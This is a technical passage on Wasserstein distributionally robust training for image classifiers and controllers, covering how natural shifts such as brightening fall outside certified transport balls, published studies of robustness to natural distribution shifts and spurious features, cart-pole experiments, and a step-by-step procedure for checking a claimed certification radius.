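Gao and Kleywegt's worst-case distribution for a sample of N images needs at most N + 1 points, because dividing the budget among the images' best destinations is a linear programme with a single budget constraint. Such a programme has a solution that splits the probability of at most one image. Kuhn and colleagues describe earlier proofs that gave bounds of N + 3 and then N + 2 points. They also note that N points are enough if the loss is concave and the data space is bounded, but that for other losses there may be no N-point distribution that reaches the worst case.

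Sometimes no worst-case distribution exists. In one of Gao and Kleywegt's examples, the data all sit at zero, the transport cost is the distance moved, and the loss is zero up to some threshold and then rises with slope 1. Take a threshold of 1 and a radius of 0.1. If the adversary moves a share s of the probability to 0.1/s, the average loss is 0.1 − s. The adversary can always raise the average loss by moving a smaller share farther, such as one millionth of the data to a distance of 100,000. This can't happen with images, because pixel values have limits.

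Weather such as fog changes all the images taken in it in related ways, whichever network processes them. The worst-case distribution instead changes each image separately and depends on the network, so retraining the network produces a different distribution.

In the running example, the adversary with √ρ = 0.2 multiplies every point by 1.2, which moves points away from zero and raises the average loss from 1 to 1.44. Adding 0.2 to every point has the same transport cost but moves half the points towards zero, so the average loss rises only to 1.04. For this shift, the certificate overstates the increase by a factor of eleven.

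### The arithmetic of a brighter day

A 32 × 32 colour image has 3,072 pixel values. On a scale from 0 to 1, adding 0.1 to each of them moves the image by

0.1 × √3,072 ≈ 5.54

in Euclidean distance. The usual attack limit for such images is 0.5. If every image in a dataset brightens in this way, the new distribution lies eleven times as far from the old one as a ball with √ρ = 0.5 allows. The largest uniform brightening inside the ball is 0.009 per pixel value, or about two levels on the usual scale from 0 to 255.

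No transport plan can lower the distance by matching each brightened image with a different original that was already bright. Under any plan, the average displacement equals the difference between the two datasets' mean images, and the root-mean-square displacement is at least the length of that average. The means differ by 0.1 in every pixel value, so the distance is at least 5.54.

The ball allows an average squared displacement of up to 0.25. Brightening one image this much takes 30.7, so at most 0.8% of the images can brighten. A certificate for this ball covers deployment where one image in 123 has the brighter light and nothing else changes, but not a whole sunny week in which every image has it.

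Distance also depends on resolution. In a 224 × 224 image, the same brightening is a move of 38.8, seven times as far as in a 32 × 32 image. Small changes of position can also produce large distances. If a 32 × 32 image is black on the left and white on the right, shifting the boundary sideways by one pixel flips 96 values between 0 and 1 and moves the image by 9.8.

A natural shift can lie far outside a ball and still raise the loss less than the worst distribution inside it. Let G be the length of an image's loss gradient. Moving 0.5 along the gradient raises the loss by about 0.5G. If the gradient had a random direction among 3,072 dimensions, its component along the brightness direction would typically be about G/√3,072. Brightening by 5.54 would then change the loss by about 0.1G, upwards for some images and downwards for others. Real gradients aren't random, and a straight-line approximation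 is unreliable over such a distance, so this calculation is only an illustration.

In the earlier comparison of grey-level histograms, Wasserstein distance ranked a photograph and its darkened copy as a person would. Gao and Kleywegt were comparing only the grey levels within each picture, ignoring where the pixels were. A certificate for a camera network instead treats each whole image as one point in thousands of dimensions, and the distance between such points matches human perception much less closely.

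### Robust networks on new photographs

Training against an adversary could still help outside the ball if it taught a network to rely on more stable features. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) tested this on 204 classifiers for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The study counted a shift as natural only if the test images were unmodified. One of its test sets, ImageNetV2, came from repeating ImageNet's original collection procedure.

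More accurate networks usually also do better on shifted images, so comparing accuracy after the shift isn't enough to measure robustness. Taori and colleagues compare a network whose accuracy falls from 80% to 75% with one that falls from 90% to 76%. The second is more accurate on the shifted images but loses 14 points instead of 5. They therefore fitted a curve that predicts shifted accuracy from ordinary accuracy, using 78 networks with no special robustness training. Effective robustness is the number of points by which a network beats this prediction. Relative robustness is the change in shifted accuracy that a training method produces.

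Resistance to pointwise attacks was almost uncorrelated with effective robustness on ImageNetV2 (−0.05). The correlation was 0.24 for resistance to artificial corruptions such as noise and blur.

Two other tests gave better results. In one, Taori and colleagues took short runs of nearly identical video frames and scored each network on its worst frame in each run. Adversarially trained networks had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on one video collection and 4.9 on the other. But they started from lower accuracy, and among ResNet-50 networks, adversarial training lowered worst-frame accuracy by an average of 8.5 points on the first collection and 0.7 on the second. The other test used paintings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet objects. One adversarially trained network scored 22.7 points above its predicted accuracy and 5.7 points above its ordinary counterpart. Paintings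 are very far from photographs in pixel distance, so a Wasserstein ball can't explain this gain.

The collection included no networks produced by distributionally robust training, because Taori and colleagues knew of none for ImageNet. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues partly fill this gap with the CIFAR-10 networks from their comparison of training methods. CIFAR-10.1 and CIFAR-10.2 are newer sets of natural photographs with the same ten classes, and CIFAR-10-C applies 15 artificial corruptions at five severity levels.

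| Training method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.1 | CIFAR-10.2 | Corruptions, average | Corruptions, severest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.12% | 87.12% | 83.14% | 81.92% | 68.41% |
| Plain penalised | 90.08% | 80.27% | 76.16% | 79.20% | 69.74% |
| Pointwise | 90.05% | 80.28% | 76.81% | 79.89% | 70.12% |
| Multi-start | 91.39% | 82.23% | 78.45% | 83.23% | 74.51% |
| Convex-network map | 91.41% | 82.56% | 80.12% | 82.77% | 73.95% |

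Ordinary training is the most accurate on both sets of new photographs, CIFAR-10.1 and CIFAR-10.2. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues describe their two new methods' results as genuine generalisation, which is fair only in comparison with the other robust methods. The convex-network map is 1.7 points behind ordinary training on CIFAR-10, but 4.6 points behind on CIFAR-10.1 and 3.0 on CIFAR-10.2. Its lower starting accuracy might explain part of the wider gap, since less accurate networks often lose more under a shift. The study can't check this because it includes only one ordinarily trained network, which is too few to show how the loss varies with starting accuracy.

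Training on more varied data has worked better. Taori and colleagues found that it was the only intervention that helped across several natural shifts, although the gains were small and inconsistent. The best ImageNetV2 results came from networks trained on much larger collections, but another network trained on 300 million images had an effective robustness of −0.23 points. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) reports much larger gains for CLIP, a family of networks that learn from images paired with text. CLIP models, trained without ImageNet's labels or a transport adversary, reduced the gap between ordinary and shifted accuracy by up to 75% over seven natural shifts.

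### How robust training can favour backgrounds

Networks often use spurious features, which predict the label in the training data but do not determine it. A boat detector may rely on water, for example. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, show that adversarial training can increase reliance on spurious features. If a network uses only the features that determine the label, the adversary can concentrate its perturbation budget on those. Using more features forces the adversary to spread that budget across them.

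A small regression problem shows that the same thing happens with a Wasserstein adversary. Let the label be x1 plus noise with standard deviation 0.1, where x1 is standard normal. A second feature, x2, always equals x1 in the training data. Predicting with x1 alone and predicting with (x1 + x2)/2 give the same ordinary mean squared error, 0.01. Their coefficient vectors have lengths 1 and 0.71. By the closed formula for linear regression, with √ρ = 0.2, the worst average losses are

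(0.1 + 0.2 × 1)² = 0.09 and (0.1 + 0.2 × 0.71)² ≈ 0.058.

Robust training therefore favors the second predictor, which uses both features. Now suppose that x2 becomes independent of x1 in a new environment but keeps its variance. The first predictor's error stays at 0.01, while the second's rises to 0.51, even though the second has the better certificate. The certificate remains valid because, with labels fixed, this change has a root-mean-square displacement of about 1.35, almost seven times the radius.

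The transport cost determines whether this happens. If distance means the largest change to any one feature, the adversary can change x2 without reducing its change to x1. Both predictors then have the same worst-case loss. If x2 were three times as large as x1, however, a given change would disturb x2 less, and robust training would favour it. Moayeri and colleagues derive both effects for pointwise adversarial training.

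They then tested 20 pointwise adversarially trained ImageNet networks, half trained against changes limited in Euclidean size and half against changes limited in how much any pixel can change. Accuracy fell more on ObjectNet than the networks' lower ImageNet accuracy would explain. ObjectNet contains photographs of household objects in people's homes and breaks many of the usual links between objects and backgrounds. They found no extra loss on artificially corrupted ImageNet images, which leave those links intact.

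Two further tests changed the backgrounds directly.

- ImageNet-9 pastes objects onto backgrounds taken either from the same class or at random. The random backgrounds reduced accuracy by more than they did for ordinary training in nine of the ten Euclidean networks and five of the other ten. In relative terms, the fall was 18.9% for one strongly trained Euclidean network and 9.7% for its ordinary counterpart.
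- Waterbirds puts land birds on water backgrounds and water birds on land, after training in which 95% of backgrounds matched the bird. The loss of accuracy on mismatched backgrounds was larger than for ordinary training in all ten Euclidean networks and six of the other ten.

In a separate experiment on CIFAR-10, Moayeri and colleagues tinted most images in five classes red and most in the other five green. The more reliably the tint matched the class, the better the networks withstood attacks on test images that kept the tint. Robustness to attack can therefore come partly from a shortcut that fails on images from other places. A runway detector might similarly rely on the buildings around one airport, and attacking images from that airport wouldn't reveal this reliance.

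The evidence is strongest for pointwise training with Euclidean distance. None of the 20 networks used a transport penalty, and the theory assumes that spurious and relevant features are separate inputs, which is rarely true of pixels. The regression example resolves the doubt about the transport penalty, but only for linear models.

### Corruptions and changes in physics

Robust training does better when the shift resembles many small, unhelpful changes to the input. At the most severe of the five corruption levels, every robust method in the CIFAR-10 table beats ordinary training. The multi-start method overtakes ordinary training at the third level and is six points ahead at the fifth.

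On average, plain penalised training keeps 87.9% of its clean accuracy under corruption and ordinary training keeps 88.0%, so the penalty gives no benefit beyond what clean accuracy predicts. This agrees with what Moayeri and colleagues found for pointwise training on ImageNet. The multi-start method keeps 91.1%, a real improvement.

One couldn't have predicted the improvement from a certificate with √ρ = 0.5. Independent noise with a standard deviation of only 0.01 in each pixel value moves a small colour image by 0.55, so clearly visible noise on every image lies well outside the ball. The improvement is an experimental result about training, and one has to test it again for each kind of corruption.

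Control problems give the most favourable results. Sinha and colleagues trained a controller to balance a pole on a moving cart for up to 400 steps. During training, an adversary nudged the pole's angle and angular velocity after each step, subject to a transport penalty. After training, they changed the physics by doubling the pole's mass, halving its length or making gravity five times as strong. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues used a limit of 1,000 steps and an adversary that changed the pole's mass and length directly. The table gives the average number of steps before failure or the step limit.

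| Environment | Sinha and colleagues: ordinary | Robust | Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues: ordinary | Plain penalised | Convex-network map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 399.7 | 400.0 | 186.4 | 342.4 | 829.3 |
| Heavy pole | 150.1 | 334.0 | 178.6 | 278.8 | 725.2 |
| Short pole | 245.2 | 400.0 | 155.6 | 236.4 | 561.7 |
| Strong gravity | 189.8 | 398.5 | 157.6 | 238.4 | 472.5 |

In the experiment by Sinha and colleagues, both controllers balance the pole almost perfectly under the original physics, so their results under the new physics show a clear gain in robustness. The training adversary never changed the mass, length or gravity, but a wrong value for any of these produces a small error in the pole's predicted motion at every step, much like the adversary's nudges. This similarity probably explains why the training carried over to the new physics.

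The newer results are harder to interpret because the ordinary controller is weak even under the original physics, where it lasts 186 of 1,000 steps. It keeps 96% of that performance with a heavy pole and 85% with strong gravity, while the controller trained with the convex-network map keeps 87% and 57% of its own. Much of the advantage therefore comes from a better controller overall, not from a smaller loss under shift. The robust controllers also trained on 64 ordinary and 64 altered environments at each update, which may have helped them explore.

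In absolute terms, the convex-network map performed best in every comparison, including those under stronger gravity, even though its adversary couldn't alter gravity in training. The harder tests also used masses and lengths outside the training range. The penalty γ had no simple effect on performance. Under the original physics, policies from plain penalised training lasted 383 steps at γ = 0.1, 255 at γ = 0.5 and 342 at γ = 1.

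Neither study computed a certificate for the changed physics. The results support the training method and the idea of perturbing a few physical quantities, but they don't show that any particular pole lies within a proved radius.

### A valid bound need not be realistic

The certificate can be useful even if its worst case never occurs, because the bound holds for any natural shift inside the Wasserstein ball. The bound may be pessimistic, as it was when every point moved by 0.2, but for safety it is better to overestimate the risk than to underestimate it.

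The defence works only for shifts inside the ball, and the brightness example shows that ordinary changes can lie far outside it. Enlarging the ball to contain them rarely helps. A ball with √ρ = 5.54 would also allow every image to move that far along its own worst direction, and most classifiers would then fail completely. A more promising reply is to lower the transport cost of likely changes while keeping it high for unlikely ones.

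If engineers know the likely directions of shift, they can give movement in those directions less weight in the transport cost. Suppose they weight movement along the brightness direction at 1/200 of its usual value. Brightening every image by 0.1 then has a transport cost of 30.7/200 ≈ 0.15, which fits inside a ball of radius 0.25. But the penalty's curvature in that direction is also 200 times smaller. If the loss curves upwards there, keeping the penalised loss concave may require a much larger γ, which makes the certificate looser. The lower weight also applies only to brightness, so fog and a dirty lens need their own weights.

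### Distance between learned features

Volpi and colleagues define the transport cost as half the squared distance between two images' features, with labels fixed as usual. The features are the outputs of the network's last hidden layer, which the final layer uses to make its prediction. Two images can then be close even if their pixels differ greatly, for example a grey picture and a coloured version of it.

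One training method alternates between ordinary training and moving examples to raise the penalised loss. It adds the moved examples to the dataset, and each new round starts from the previous round's examples, so the data can drift away from the source. Because the size of a future shift is unknown, the method trains several networks with different penalties and uses the most confident one for each test image. It improved digit recognition on unfamiliar datasets and the labelling of street scenes in different seasons and weather.

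These results support using feature distance to generate useful training data. This is a weaker claim than saying that a feature-space radius describes changes in weather. *Out-of-Domain Generalization from a Single Source* (2021), a later version of the approach, relaxes the limit on feature distance because that limit keeps new examples too close to the originals. The change is sensible for training, but it weakens the guarantee.

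A radius in feature space has no fixed unit. Multiplying all the features by 10 and dividing the final layer's weights by 10 leaves the network's predictions unchanged but makes every squared distance between features 100 times as large. A published radius of 0.25 therefore can't be interpreted until someone measures how far known changes, such as fog or dusk, move that network's features. Training changes the features, so the measurement has to be made on the trained network.

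Measuring distance in the network's own features also risks circularity. If a network handles fog badly, fog probably moves its features a long way, so foggy images fall outside the ball. The certificate can then look good because it excludes the images the network finds difficult. Conversely, if a network gives the same features to runways in two different positions, the distance between the two images is zero. The ball keeps the old label, so it contains the new image with the wrong position attached.

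The features could instead come from a separate, fixed network. Its distances wouldn't depend on the network under test, so certificates could be compared across networks. But any input change that leaves the fixed network's features the same would have zero distance. The adversary could use such changes to attack the network under test, and no value of the penalty γ would limit the damage. Adding a small pixel-distance term prevents this but brings back some of the original problem.

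### Distance between scenes

Distances are easier to interpret in scene parameters than in pixels. If a simulator draws each image from the aircraft's position, the sun's angle and the light intensity, a brighter day changes one number instead of 3,072 pixel values. The distance also doesn't depend on image resolution, and pilots or weather records can help set a plausible size for it.

Each parameter still needs a scale. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues divided the changes in the pole's mass and length by the widths of their training ranges, 0.15 kg and 0.5 m, so a change of 0.15 kg counted the same as one of 0.5 m. This is reasonable, but the two changes may not be equally likely or equally dangerous. With wider training ranges, the same numerical radius would have allowed larger physical changes.

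The ball still leaves out anything the simulator doesn't model, such as wet tarmac. Even under conditions it does model, real images differ from rendered ones. Adding a term to the bound can account for that difference, but this requires limits on the distance between real and rendered images and on how much the loss can change over that distance. This brings back the problem of measuring distance between images, though perhaps over a shorter distance.

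### Checking a claimed radius

A few hundred labelled images from changed conditions can often show that a claimed radius is too small, but it is harder to show that the radius is large enough. The following procedure assumes squared Euclidean distance between pixels, but most of it works for other transport costs.

1. Fix the network, the loss, the cost and the radius before looking at the shifted data. Write down what one unit of distance means for a familiar change, such as 0.01 in brightness.
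2. Compare the labels. If changing a label has infinite cost and the label frequencies differ, reweight the reference data and recompute the certificate. For continuous labels such as aircraft positions, the safest test is to record or simulate the same positions under both conditions.
3. Find a lower bound on the distance. The length of the difference between the two mean images is one. If the winter images are darker by 0.03 in every pixel value, the distance is at least 0.03 × 55.4 ≈ 1.66, and a ball with √ρ = 0.5 doesn't contain them.
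4. Find an upper bound from pairs. Photograph or simulate the same scenes in both conditions and average the squared distances within the pairs. The pairing is a valid transport plan, so if the average is below ρ, with a margin for sampling error, the shift lies inside the ball.
5. Work out how often the shift may occur. If it moves images by a root-mean-square distance d, the ball contains any mixture in which at most a share ρ/d² of the images come from the new conditions.
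6. Measure the average loss on the shifted images, and compare it with both the certificate and the loss of an ordinarily trained network.

Sampling error affects even the simplest of these tests. If average brightness varies between images with a standard deviation of 0.12, the difference between two sets of 10,000 images has a standard error of 0.0017. Multiplying by 55.4 gives an error of about 0.09 in the distance, which matters when √ρ = 0.5. For the whole mean image, the errors in thousands of pixel values add up and can make two samples from the same distribution look different. It is therefore better to compare the means along a few directions chosen beforehand, such as brightness or contrast.

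Computing the best matching between unpaired images usually gives an upper bound too loose to be useful. In thousands of dimensions, even two samples from the same distribution can be far apart, so the matching distance is large whether or not the distribution has changed. Without paired images, the lower and upper bounds may not settle the question.

The measured loss has a different meaning on each side of the boundary.

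| Position of the shift | Measured loss below the certificate | Measured loss above the certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Proved inside the ball | As expected; a wide gap means the bound is pessimistic for this shift | The certificate is wrong, unless sampling error explains the excess |
| Proved outside the ball | Good performance that the certificate didn't guarantee | No contradiction, but the radius is too small for these conditions |
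| Undecided | No evidence that the radius is large enough | Either the shift is outside or the certificate is wrong |

Engineers who use the shifted data to choose a new radius need other data to test it. The best test data come from a condition that played no part in the choice, such as another airport or another winter. For a landing system, the new images should also come from flights with the controller that will be used, since a different controller would lead to different views of the runway.
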